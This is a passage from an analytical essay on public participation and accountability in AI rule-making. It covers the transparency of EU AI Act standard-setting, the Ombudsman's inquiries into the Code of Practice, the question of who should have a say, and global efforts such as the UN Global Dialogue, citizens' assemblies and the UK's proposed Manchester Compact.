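Corporate Europe Observatory, the group that investigated lobbying on the Code, based a complaint on these judgments. It argues that because harmonised standards are part of EU law, the Commission must ensure that the organisations developing them work openly and are accountable. It wants the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, have consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests.

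That goes further than either judgment. In 2024 the Court was protecting people who have to comply with a finished text. The European Ombudsman pointed out in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of April 2026, that the Court took no position on whether the public may also see agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

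The 2018 *De Capitani* judgment may help the campaigners more. The EU's General Court overturned the European Parliament's refusal to release documents from closed negotiations on a bill, because citizens should be able to follow in detail how a law is made. The judgment doesn't apply directly to standards, which are not bills, but its reasoning suits them because companies will follow them much as they follow a law.

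In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission argued that a standard gives no presumption of conformity until it is cited, so a draft has no legal effects and is not part of EU law. It took the same view of minutes and experts' contributions. It added that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, so it had to refuse.

The Commission is probably right about what the Court decided in 2024. Its argument is less convincing as a defence of closed drafting, because people would get a right to the text only when they could no longer easily influence it. If a consumer group found a serious gap in a bias standard the day after citation, it would have to persuade Parliament or a government to object, and then persuade the Commission to restrict a standard it had just approved. Meanwhile, companies would be building products around the text.

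The Commission also said that the department in charge does not receive JTC 21's agendas and minutes directly and holds no documents showing the experts' affiliations. Yet five AI Office officials can open JTC 21's folders on the standards organisations' online platform, which shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs them. The officials may therefore not know who employs some of the experts writing the standards, which seems worse than knowing and refusing to disclose it.

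### How much discretion the law leaves

An older objection to letting private bodies write public rules comes from *Meroni* (1958), in which the Court held that European institutions may delegate clearly defined executive powers to private bodies, but not wide discretion. *James Elliott* fits that principle as long as the legislation tightly constrains the standard. A law on crushed stone can do this fairly well, but Article 10 of the AI Act requires "appropriate measures" against bias without defining what counts as fair.

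Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women meet the employer's criteria. An AI tool that picks those 80 people makes no errors for either sex, but it selects 50% of the men and 30% of the women. The tool would pass a standard that required equal error rates and fail one that required similar selection rates. More testing can't show which standard is right, because the answer depends on whether the employer's criteria are fair.

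JTC 21 is drafting a standard, prEN 18283, which opened for public comment in October 2026 and will help determine how companies test for bias (Napolitano, 2026, *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*). Public authorities can also judge whether a system discriminates. In 2025, equality bodies in the Netherlands and France both decided that Facebook's system for showing job advertisements discriminated by sex. Companies that follow the new standard will still have to obey discrimination law, but they will be presumed to meet the AI Act's own rules on bias.

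BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), a paper by the European federation of consumer groups, recommends that the EU never use standards to define ethical values or fundamental rights, and that laws be precise enough to leave standards organisations little to interpret. This would return the choice between equal error rates and equal selection rates to elected legislators. But a precise rule for hiring may suit medical diagnosis badly, and Parliament would have to write a separate rule for each. It could at least decide which kinds of unequal result a company must justify, and leave the test methods to JTC 21.

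### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, on 16 July 2025. She opened inquiry 1974/2025 on 26 September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked the Commission 13 questions and requested to inspect internal documents, including the names and affiliations of JTC 21's members.

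Anjinho observed that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. She also challenged the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for the content of standards or how the organisations produced them. In *James Elliott*, the Court had relied on the Commission's "detailed monitoring" of that work.

The Commission replied on 12 February 2026 that this quotation was incomplete, and accepted that it had a central role before, during and after the drafting. Seven of its officials had registered as observers in JTC 21. CEN and CENELEC had to report every six months, including on how they had involved small businesses and societal groups. In February 2025, about a dozen officials had reviewed all the draft standards and found problems with their level of detail, scope and how they fitted together. The Commission also listed reforms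 it had made after *James Elliott*, although the first one it named, a handbook, dates from 2015, a year before the judgment.

The Commission could point to one clear refusal, which is better evidence of control than attending meetings. Reusing ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, would have been convenient, but the Commission judged it unsuitable because the standard's concept of risk differs fundamentally from the Act's. In ISO's management standards, risk generally means uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and rights. A company could manage the first kind of risk well by insuring itself against lawsuits, without protecting anyone from its product.

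The AI Office unit that advises JTC 21's experts will also help assess their work. Its officials will know the text well after years of meetings, but they may find it awkward to reject a standard they helped shape. An assessor from outside the unit would be a useful check.

Anjinho was satisfied with much of the reply, but not with what it said about transparency. In April she asked for a meeting on whether the Commission had legal means to make the standards organisations more open. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) states that she found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November 2026. She thought the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the organisations accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to increase civil society's participation. But she stressed that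 procedures for designing such measures should be transparent. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards organisations more open, and suggested ways to do so.

Two days later, the European Ombudsman published *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The title highlights the request for more transparency rather than the finding that cleared the Commission. The Commission can say that it broke no rule of good administration, while the campaigners can say that the Ombudsman shares their main concern.

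Anjinho could judge only the Commission's conduct, because CEN and CENELEC are private associations. She also can't order the Commission to follow her suggestions, and her finding of no maladministration doesn't mean that the public has enough say.

The Commission writes the requests for standards and could make publishing experts' affiliations a condition of the next one. It also has leverage because it funds the standards organisations. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) reports that the Commission has proposed a new regulation on standards to replace the one from 2012. Parliament and the Council could go further by adding to it a duty to publish minutes and affiliations, which would end the argument over what the two judgments imply.

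### Nine percent and more than half

Corporate Europe Observatory reported that civil society made up 9 percent of JTC 21. The Commission told Anjinho that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of its experts.

Both figures can be right because they count different groups. Suppose JTC 21 had 100 experts: 9 from civil society, 12 from public authorities, 20 from universities, 47 from companies and consultancies, and 12 who called themselves independent. Civil society's share would be 9 percent, and the Commission's broader group would make up 53 percent.

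The category of independents is the most doubtful. A self-employed consultant might tick "independent" on a form, while campaigners interested in who the consultant's clients are would count the same person as business. The Commission had no official statistics of its own and relied on a questionnaire that JTC 21's Inclusiveness task group launched in March 2025, after the campaigners had made their own count. If some experts did not answer, those who cared most about inclusion may have been the most likely to respond. The results are on the standards organisations' platform, which requires a login, so most outsiders can't check them.

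The Commission defended a large role for industry on the grounds that turning legal duties into technical specifications takes specialist knowledge and that companies are the main users of the result. It also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21, because a ban on conflicts of interest would keep out AI providers. That is a fair objection to a ban, but JTC 21 could publish each expert's employer and paying clients without excluding anyone. In the Commission's expert groups, companies can already sit openly as representatives of an interest.

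As with the Code, staff time matters as well as numbers. The EU pays the four groups it consults. The figures below are yearly averages for all their standards work, of which AI is only a part.

| Group | Speaks for | EU grants a year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBS | Small businesses | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk and quality management |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
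| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the Inclusiveness task group |

EU funding for the groups that represent small firms, trade unions and other interests in standard-setting comes to about €4.2 million, and nearly two-fifths of it goes to a business organisation, Small Business Standards (SBS). SBS has good reason to take part, since small firms have trouble following standards that large ones write. But the trade unions' €366,000 has to cover every product field they work in, so it can't pay for many AI specialists. The Commission says EU money offsets most of the groups' costs, but acknowledges that they struggle with long procedures and a lack of skills.

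Even so, these groups have influence in JTC 21. SBS's working group hosted the standard on quality management, and nonprofits such as 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online, also take part. But none of them has a final vote. A trade union that loses an argument in JTC 21 has to persuade the national bodies one country at a time, and the Commission reports that the groups find this fragmentation damaging.

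### Smaller groups and faster drafts

Unions and their allies have tried to bring more people into standard-setting. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which has about 500 subscribers, exists to encourage "a large participation of all stakeholders". In October 2025, however, CEN and CENELEC handed the drafting of the most delayed AI standards to small groups of experts in order to get them finished. They also allowed a standard to be published directly after a successful enquiry, without a separate final vote.

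They were under pressure to deal with the delay, because the high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026 and the Commission had urged them to act. The Commission had also complained that the drafts fitted together badly, and ten people can produce a more consistent text than a hundred.

A small drafting group mainly disadvantages groups with few experts. If 3 out of 100 experts came from consumer groups, and 10 of the 100 were picked at random, there would be a 73 percent chance of picking none of the three. Nobody would pick drafters at random, but choosing them for technical skill and free time would probably favour large companies even more. The other experts can still comment on the draft, but they would be in roughly the same position as civil society groups under the EU's Code, reacting to a text that other people control.

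The Council lists the accountability checks that followed the Court's rulings among the causes of slow standards, along with recurring flaws in the drafts. Those checks protect the public, so leaving consumer groups out of the drafting would be a poor way to recover the time. Reserving a seat in each small drafting group for a consumer or worker representative would add little delay.

CEN and CENELEC's hurry in October 2025 also turned out to be less necessary than it had seemed, because the Digital Omnibus postponed the first high-risk rules by 16 months in July 2026. The two bodies could not have counted on that delay, but legislators could avoid the same trade-off next time by making a new duty apply only once its standard has been ready for a set period.

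### The first cited standard and general-purpose models

On 14 October 2026 the Commission cited the first standard for the AI Act, EN 18286. It covers quality management systems, the sets of procedures by which companies design and test products, handle data, and deal with complaints and accidents. The Commission had rejected another standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for the duty that EN 18286 covers.

The Commission was correct when it told Anjinho that no AI standard yet had legal effects, but this citation changed that. The 2024 judgment should now entitle anyone to read EN 18286. On the Commission's view, the records of how experts wrote it remain closed, even though the draft they explain has become part of EU law. A court would find it harder to rule on access to these records than to those of an unfinished draft.

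JTC 21's current standards don't cover general-purpose models, but they suggest what could happen if the Commission requested standards that did. The first problem would be time, because at the average of six years from request to citation, standards requested in early 2027 would be cited in early 2033, when the models might be very different.

Drafting could also become less open, even though a standard would have more legal force than the Code. The chairs of the Code published three drafts, which let people notice that discrimination had moved off the mandatory list. In JTC 21, a change like that between two working drafts would stay confidential, and the public would see only the version that went to the enquiry.

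A third difficulty is that the Code's safety chapter would have difficulty meeting the criteria the Commission uses to check standards, which require clear wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices and tests that others can repeat. The chapter lets each company choose its own risk tiers and an "appropriate" safety margin. The experts could fix this by writing actual limits into the standard, but then a private committee would decide how much danger Europeans should bear. Or they could specify only the procedure for setting a limit, much as a quality management standard does, and leave the limit to the companies. The second seems more likely, because experts from rival companies can agree much more easily on the need for a procedure than on a number.

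There would also be fewer independent specialists to choose from. Thousands of firms make or use high-risk systems, and their interests often conflict. But only a few companies make the most advanced general-purpose models, and they hold much of the practical knowledge about testing such models. Strict disclosure of affiliations would matter more here than for any standard JTC 21 has produced.

It would be safer for a public body to set the limit on risk first. The Commission could then include that limit in its request to the standards organisations, and the experts would work out how to test for it. Their discretion would be much closer to what the Court had in mind in *James Elliott*.

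### Who controls the Code

The problem of control already arises with the Code. The AI Act requires providers to document how much energy a model uses, but the Code makes an exception when the data are missing. *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports a complaint by Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, that this exception breaks the Act and makes the duty unenforceable.

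The disagreement concerns a narrow case, in which a developer rents computers from a cloud company and may not know how much electricity they used. The Act lets a developer that doesn't know the figure estimate it from the computing resources used. If the Code excuses the developer from giving any figure, it would then have little reason to press the cloud company for the data.

Lagodinsky asked the Commission to bring the Code into line with the Act, but the Commission answered that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate. Anjinho opened a second inquiry, case 3162/2025, on 19 February 2026, as recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. She asked the Commission to explain why it could not assess individual parts of the Code, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines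 assisting AI Act implementation*.

The Commission's position has some basis, because independent chairs wrote the Code and companies signed it. An official who rewrote a clause afterwards would be changing what the companies had agreed to. But an assessor surely can't conclude that the measures together satisfy the law without being able to say whether any one of them falls short. The Commission could also have raised the energy exception before it found the Code adequate, since its own AI Office ran the drafting.

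Oddly, standards are treated differently. When Parliament or a member state objects to a cited standard, the Commission can keep part of its legal effect and restrict the rest.

| | Harmonised standard | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Experts whom national bodies appoint | Independent chairs whom the AI Office appointed |
| Public access to drafts | At the enquiry | Three drafts during the process |
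| Who approves the text | National bodies vote, then the Commission decides on citation | The Commission assesses whether it is adequate |
| Partial approval | Possible | Not possible, according to the Commission |
| Objection by Parliament | Through a formal procedure | No equivalent procedure |
| Legal effect | Presumption of conformity | A recognised way to show compliance |

Lagodinsky also wanted the Commission to approve the Code through an implementing act, so that it would apply uniformly across the EU. This fits awkwardly with his first request, because approving the Code unchanged would have given the energy exception more authority. The correction would have had to come first. But an implementing act would have involved national governments, whose representatives vote on such acts in committee, and the Commission would have had to defend its decision.

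Legislators removed that option while the inquiry was under way. Parliament adopted its position on the Digital Omnibus on 16 June and the Council decided on 29 June (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). National governments will therefore get no vote on a code. This choice has some democratic backing because elected politicians made it, but it also leaves them with less control over the next version of the Code.

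Ombudswoman Anjinho closed the inquiry in October. She encouraged the Commission to meet the AI Act's objectives for energy consumption data, but this doesn't oblige the Commission to change the Code (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

The Code's weak legal status may protect it from challenge. The Commission cites a standard through a formal decision, published in the part of the Official Journal reserved for legislation, and the Court has said it can interpret the standard. The Commission's assessment of the Code has much less legal effect, so anyone who thinks the energy exception is unlawful may struggle to find a decision to challenge. Rejecting the whole Code and writing common rules instead would be a drastic way to obtain one missing figure, and the signatories would lose a text they rely on.

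The AI Office has a simpler remedy. It can ask a signatory for its energy estimate whatever the Code allows, because a voluntary code can't cancel a duty in the Act. If the company refused and cited the Code's exception, the Office could fine it, and the company could challenge the fine in court. Judges would then have to decide whether a clause that no parliament voted on can excuse a company from a duty in the Act.

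## Which public should be heard when models are used worldwide

A company that adds a safeguard to satisfy the EU's Code may well ship the same model in Kenya, since keeping separate versions costs money. Kenyans then get the safeguard, along with any gaps the Code left, without having voted for anyone who wrote the Code.

Political theorists use the term "boundary problem" for the question of who belongs to a democratic public. A vote can't settle it, because someone would first have to decide who may vote. The paper *The boundary problem* adds that a group also needs to know which decisions it is entitled to make.

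### The people affected and the people bound

One answer is that everyone a decision affects should have a say in it. Warren (2017) writes in *The All Affected Interests Principle* that this idea is appealing because people should want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives.

Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, argues that giving a vote to everyone a decision affects would, on most questions, mean including nearly everyone alive. Whom a decision affects depends on what the group decides, which depends on who is in the group, so nobody can list the affected people before choosing the voters. The only safe course is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that this is the only coherent reading of the principle, but objects that a principle that includes everybody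 can't draw a boundary, as it was originally meant to do.

The main rival principle gives a say to the people whom a law binds. In one version that Andrić (2020) discusses, a person should take part in a decision "if and only if" it legally binds them. In other versions, the test is whether the law coerces them.

Applied strictly to Article 55 of the AI Act, the legal version would have the odd result of giving a say to a handful of companies but not to 450 million Europeans, because that article binds only the providers of the most advanced models. Its defenders can answer that Europeans live under EU law as a whole and should have a say in all of it. A translator in Lyon would then have a say but one in Dakar would not, even if both lose work to the same model. Goodin also pointed out that laws can bind foreigners who had no part in making them, as the AI Act does with American companies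 that sell in Europe.

| Person | If everyone affected has a say | If everyone bound by the law has a say |
|---|---|---|
| A data worker in Nairobi who labels violent text for an American company | A say in the EU's rules | A say in Kenyan labour law, but not in the EU's rules |
| A translator in Dakar who never uses chatbots but loses clients to one | A say in the EU's rules | No say in the EU's rules |
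| Someone born in 2080 | A claim to a say, but no way to use it | The same, if the law is still in force |

Drafters who listen only to users miss how rules affect data workers. Time magazine reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers had earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of abuse and violence for a safety filter that OpenAI built. A rule that requires better filters protects users, but it may also require workers to read more of this material. The workers could tell drafters what limits on hours or what counselling would make that bearable.

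The translator's case is harder, because every new technology takes work away from someone, and having a say in the rules does not entitle people to keep their clients. But the translator may know things a regulator needs to know, such as which mistranslations in a medical leaflet a hospital is unlikely to notice.

Future people can't take part, whichever principle decides who is included. Saunders argues in *Defining the demos* that democracy is about people acting together, so only those who can act should have a vote. He would protect outsiders by limiting the harm a group may do to them. This works quite well for people born in 2080, since a limit on irreversible harm doesn't require anyone to speak for them, but less well for the data worker, because someone still has to notice the harm and she is in the best position to do so.

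People affected by a rule could all have a say in it without having an equal say. *Future People, the All Affected Principle* describes a split between theorists who would give all affected people the same chance to take part and those who would give more influence to people with more at stake. Suppose each EU resident has five times as much at stake in a European rule as each of the other 7.8 billion people in the world. In an assembly of 100, equal chances would give EU residents about 5 seats, and weighting by stakes would give them about 22. Somebody has to choose the multiplier, and EU residents and Kenyans would probably choose different ones.

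Erman and Furendal (2025), in *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, write that who should have a say depends on why people value democracy. The Kenyan worker has a strong claim if the point of democracy is to protect people's interests, but a weaker one if the point is that people should govern themselves under common laws. It seems reasonable to use both principles for AI rules. Drafters should hear from anyone a rule seriously affects, wherever they live, while institutions that answer to the people bound by the rule should keep the final decision.

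### The UN's first Global Dialogue

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the broadest official attempt to include other countries. The General Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025, and it first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations came from 163 countries, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers, but Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes an event at which the Dialogue's co-chairs gave a figure of 2,200.

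According to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), the countries most exposed to AI's consequences have had the least influence on its rules, and the UN presented the Dialogue as a correction that gives every government "an equal seat". The Global South Alliance's *GSA Written submission to the UNGD April 2026* (2026) argues that this matters to countries that mostly use systems built elsewhere because of the risk of "ethics dumping", in which companies try out experimental AI in places that have no rules against it.

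When governments have equal seats, people in small countries get far more representation than people in large ones. Saint Kitts and Nevis, which will co-chair the next Dialogue, has about 47,000 residents, so each of them has roughly 30,000 times as much representation as a resident of India. Many participating governments also don't allow their citizens to vote them out.

The UN also consulted more widely, holding regional, thematic and online meetings over six months and receiving more than 1,500 written submissions from organisations and individuals. Among these self-selected respondents, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to develop and govern AI themselves. Most other groups put safety first.

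The result was a non-binding summary by the two co-chairs. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the summary's four areas of "emerging convergence". Two focus on capacity, one on human rights and the protection of children, and one on increasing cooperation. None is mainly about the safety of the models, although the meeting had a session on it. Governments may not have converged on safety, but a summary of what governments agree on will also tend to leave out what only others asked for. The Dialogue also can't discuss military uses of AI, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*.

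Five civil society coalitions praised the co-chairs but complained that women and Indigenous Peoples were underrepresented and that there were few chances to talk to governments directly. In Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), they ask for help with visas, confirmation for people on the speakers' list, and two weeks' notice of panel changes. A group from Bolivia that spends its travel budget on a three-minute slot needs to know that the slot is confirmed. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had warned against two days of scripted national statements.

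The CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, asked for industry and other stakeholders to take part "on equal footing with governments". Companies know a great deal that diplomats don't, which is a good reason to question them closely. But that knowledge doesn't give them the standing of a government that has to answer for the safety of millions of people.

### The campaign for a Citizens' Track

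A Citizens' Track would give ordinary people a regular place in these meetings. About 30 organisations back the Citizens' Track on AI campaign, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and groups from India, Uganda and Morocco. Connected by Data, which campaigns for public control over data, currently acts as the campaign's secretariat.

The campaign's main idea is the "docking point", a fixed place in an official process where the organisers must hear the results of public deliberation. It could be a deadline for proposing agenda items or a slot in the main session. Davies (2026), in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, asked the UN to name questions that need wider discussion and invite communities worldwide to hold assemblies on them before the 2027 Dialogue. A standing body would then track how their views had affected the discussion and report back to them. Affected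 communities would help check whether governments had kept their promises. For the first meeting the requests were more modest, such as exhibition space and video links through which citizens could question experts in Geneva. The campaign followed up on 31 July with practical recommendations for the 2027 Dialogue, which takes place in New York on 3 and 4 May.

Davies's best example is from British schools. In 2025 the Department for Education commissioned a toolkit that let teachers run discussions of generative AI in their own classrooms. More than 1,000 pupils took part over six weeks. Many worried that AI might weaken their relationships with teachers, and the government changed its standards for AI in schools. This account comes from Davies's organisation, which ran the project. The department had also asked the question itself and had the power to change the rules, an advantage the UN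 can't offer.

Local assemblies reach people an online survey misses, including the 2.2 billion who are offline. But anyone can organise one. If a company or campaign group held 50, the UN would receive 50 reports with much the same message. Assembly reports can reveal new problems, but officials shouldn't count them as votes.

The campaign may have a better chance with a single host government than with the whole UN, because a host can put a citizens' session on the agenda without asking 163 delegations. Switzerland will host the next international AI summit in Geneva in 2027, and its foreign ministry co-hosted the workshop that began the campaign's series of meetings, according to Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026).

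### Designs for a worldwide deliberation

In 2024, Connected by Data and two partners published an options paper on global citizen deliberation about AI. Patel and Wilson list its four recommendations: create docking points in institutions, invest in deliberation on a large scale, build infrastructure for learning, and work with social movements. Several designs could fit these recommendations. The table compares four and estimates one part of their cost from the $12.50 an hour that Snohomish County paid its members.

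| Design | Reach | Payments to participants | Link to a decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| One global assembly, 105 people for 42 hours | Small, but diverse | About $55,000 | Needs an institution that has promised to respond |
| Global deliberative poll, 10,000 people for 12 hours | Large enough to compare regions | About $1.5 million | The same |
| Local assemblies with a shared toolkit | Potentially very wide, but uneven | Usually none | Strongest with local and national authorities |
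| Panel beside a summit, 12 people for four days | Very small | About $5,000 | Direct contact with officials, but no duty to respond |

Interpreters, moderators and local recruiters could easily cost more than the payments. The larger sample mainly improves precision. If organisers could draw 105 people at random from the whole world, the result of a yes-or-no vote would be accurate to within about 10 percentage points, compared with 1 point for 10,000 people. But 10,000 people spread evenly over 100 countries is only 100 per country, so the poll's result for any one country would be accurate to within about 10 points. The small assembly would have about one member from each country, too few to estimate opinion in any of them.

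The Global Citizens' Assembly that met in January 2026 used a worldwide lottery to find its members. It discussed food and climate change, although Patel and Wilson had expected a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly to start work on AI early that year. Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective* describes how it worked. An algorithm picked points on a world map, favouring densely populated regions and, slightly, those threatened by climate change. Local organisations looked for candidates near each point, and the organisers chose 105 members from these candidates. The members held 14 three-hour sessions online, in groups arranged by time zone, and reached consensus on 22 calls to action.

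The extra chances for threatened regions gave slightly more weight to people with more at stake. Organisers of an assembly on AI would have a harder choice, because there is no agreement on who stands to lose most. They might favour regions with many data workers, many call centres or few regulators, and each choice would produce a different assembly.

An earlier assembly met in 2021 to discuss the climate. In the *Global Assembly Evaluation Report*, the political scientist John Dryzek calls it proof that citizens of the world can learn about a complex issue and discuss it productively. Dryzek was not a neutral judge, since he had proposed such an assembly ten years before, but the food assembly is further evidence for his claim. Neither assembly shows that governments will act on what the members say.

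Plans for AI are more ambitious. Missions Publiques' *A Coalition for Inclusive AI* announces a first round with over 10,000 people from more than 100 countries, supported by the French, Swiss and British governments. A trial with 70 students has taken place, but in May 2026 Davies still described the main round as planned. In December 2022, Meta and Stanford had already brought together more than 6,000 people from 32 countries online, though to discuss bullying in virtual reality rather than AI. The missing link to a decision-maker is easier to supply for a company's policy than for a public rule, because a company can pay for such an event and then change its own product.

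### Who is missing within a country

Including every country doesn't ensure that each one sends a fair mix of its people. On 2 October 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, announced a National Council on Artificial Intelligence to advise on the country's AI strategy. Later that month, AI by All published an open letter, *Canada's National AI Council Must Include Civil Society*. Its campaigners had sorted the council's members by background and found many from government, universities, finance and technology, but nobody clearly there to represent civil society. The announcement also didn't mention dedicated seats for Indigenous Peoples, workers, disabled people or young people.

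The letter asks for permanent representation because its supporters feel earlier consultations came too late or were too short. One consultation in 2025 lasted 30 days. The letter treats Indigenous Peoples separately from all other groups. First Nations, Inuit and Métis governments would design their participation with the federal government "on a Nation-to-Nation basis".

The two principles about the public don't fully explain that important distinction. Indigenous people in Canada are affected by AI and bound by Canadian law, like everyone else there. But they also claim that they governed themselves before Canada existed and still hold rights that its constitution recognises. A government that has a duty to negotiate with another government can't fulfil it by giving one person a seat on a committee of experts.

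A lottery could not replace that negotiation either. Inuit make up about 0.2 percent of Canada's population, so a random panel of 100 people would have an 83 percent chance of including no Inuit. If it included one, that person would have no authority to speak for the other 70,000.

For the other groups, the choice between reserved seats and a lottery is closer. A union's representative can consult members, build knowledge over years, and lose the seat for doing a bad job. But someone has to decide which groups deserve a seat and who speaks for them. The letter names disability communities, for instance, but a wheelchair user may know little about how a chatbot works for someone who is blind. A self-employed driver who belongs to no organisation may get no representative. A lottery gives the driver a chance of a seat without requiring anyone to rank the groups.

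Reserved seats are more useful on a permanent council, because its members need to follow up on promises. A lottery suits a single hard question, such as whether a benefits office may use AI to refuse a claim. Canada could use both, and have its council reply in writing to a citizens' panel. Reserved seats alone might change little, since the holders could be outvoted every time and the council only gives advice. The seats would be more useful if their holders had a right to publish a dissent.

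### What pay, translation and training change

Whichever method an organiser chooses, practical support determines who can accept the invitation. If participants are not paid, reserved seats tend to go to organisations that already have staff for such work, and seats filled by lottery tend to go to people with free weekends.

Setting a fair rate of pay for members around the world is hard. At $12.50 an hour, a member would earn $525 for 42 hours, which is more than six months' pay in a country where the average income is $1,000 a year. People there might join only for the money or feel unable to criticise the organiser. But paying local wages would give a Canadian and a Malawian very different amounts for the same work in the same session. A flat rate seems easier to defend, as long as the payment doesn't depend on what members say.

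Translation affects which participants get heard at an international meeting. Thirty languages make 435 possible pairs to translate between, so organisers would probably route everything through English, which reduces the number to 29. A Swahili speaker's point then goes through two translations before a Hindi speaker hears it, while English speakers need only one and can reply sooner. Pausing after each contribution would help, and so would letting groups talk in a shared local language first. The background papers also need translating, or some participants will have to rely on a summary that others can check against the originals.

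Training participants can make a discussion more equal because it helps people with little schooling more than those who already know the jargon. Officials who have never met a data worker could also benefit from being briefed by one before they write a rule about training data.

### A worldwide public without a government

Critics object that nobody is responsible for responding to worldwide input. Snohomish County's assembly reported to a council that had promised to respond and that local voters could remove. There is no world government to make that promise. The food assembly, for example, had links to Brazil, which hosted the COP30 climate conference, but the conference took place in November 2025, two months before the members first met. Their proposals went to journalists, scientists and policymakers at an event in London in June 2026. Brazil still held the presidency of the climate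 talks then and could use the proposals, but it had no duty to.

*The All-Affected Principle and Global Political Legitimacy* (2024) partly answers this question by defending the all-affected principle as a basis for legitimacy among the many separate institutions that already govern across borders. On this view, people can address whichever body has the power to decide, without waiting for a world government. For general-purpose AI, that might be the AI Office before its 2027 review of the Code, or a company about to change a default for users in 100 countries.

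Like other advice, input of this kind can correct mistakes but has much less influence where interests conflict. If stricter rules would cost European companies money and mainly protect people in Kenya, the European officials deciding on them would answer to the voters who would pay, not to the Kenyans who would benefit. The global assembly that Landemore and Tang propose would face the same difficulty. A promise to publish a reply would help a little, because any refusal would be on record.

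### Starting from governments

The British government wants to start with agreement among states. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which Britain will pursue as president of the G20 in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would have four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
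- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents to governments and the public.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good.

| | UN Global Dialogue | Citizens' Track | Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | All governments, with invited stakeholders | Residents, through local assemblies or a lottery | G20 governments |
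| What it produces | A summary by the co-chairs | Recommendations | An agreement, if the members accept one |
| Who could put it into effect | Any government that chooses to | Any institution that offers a docking point | The members, through their own laws |

The Compact's advantage is that the G20 includes the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models. Krasodomski (2026) writes in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs the support of both countries. But G20 agreements are political promises that no court can enforce, so each government would still have to act at home. The G20 is also much smaller than the UN. Kenya, for example, has no seat of its own and would depend on the African Union to represent it.

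Burnham said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". This states the case for elected legislators clearly, but some G20 governments, such as China's and Saudi Arabia's, don't fit that description. Leaving them out of an agreement would be more consistent with the principle, but would probably give people less protection.

In surveys that Davies cites, 72 percent of people in the UK wanted laws on AI in 2025, up from 62 percent in 2023. Britain will nevertheless seek international agreement before it passes a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). British voters can at least judge Burnham on the result. Seeking agreement first makes some sense, since a British law can't govern a laboratory in California. But if the talks drag on, people who want AI laws will be left without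 either a law or a treaty.

So far the plan relies on officials, experts and companies. Burnham discussed the risks with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Britain's AI Security Institute will publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the Institute has told the government that current safety methods have "significant limitations". The Institute is well placed to draft tests, but the public should also have a say in how much proof of safety to demand given these limitations.

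The fourth guardrail concerns public confidence, which governments can't establish by agreeing among themselves. Britain could put the draft standards to a citizens' panel at home, and to local assemblies in countries outside the G20, in time for the UN Dialogue in May 2027. That would leave Britain the rest of its presidency to change the text.
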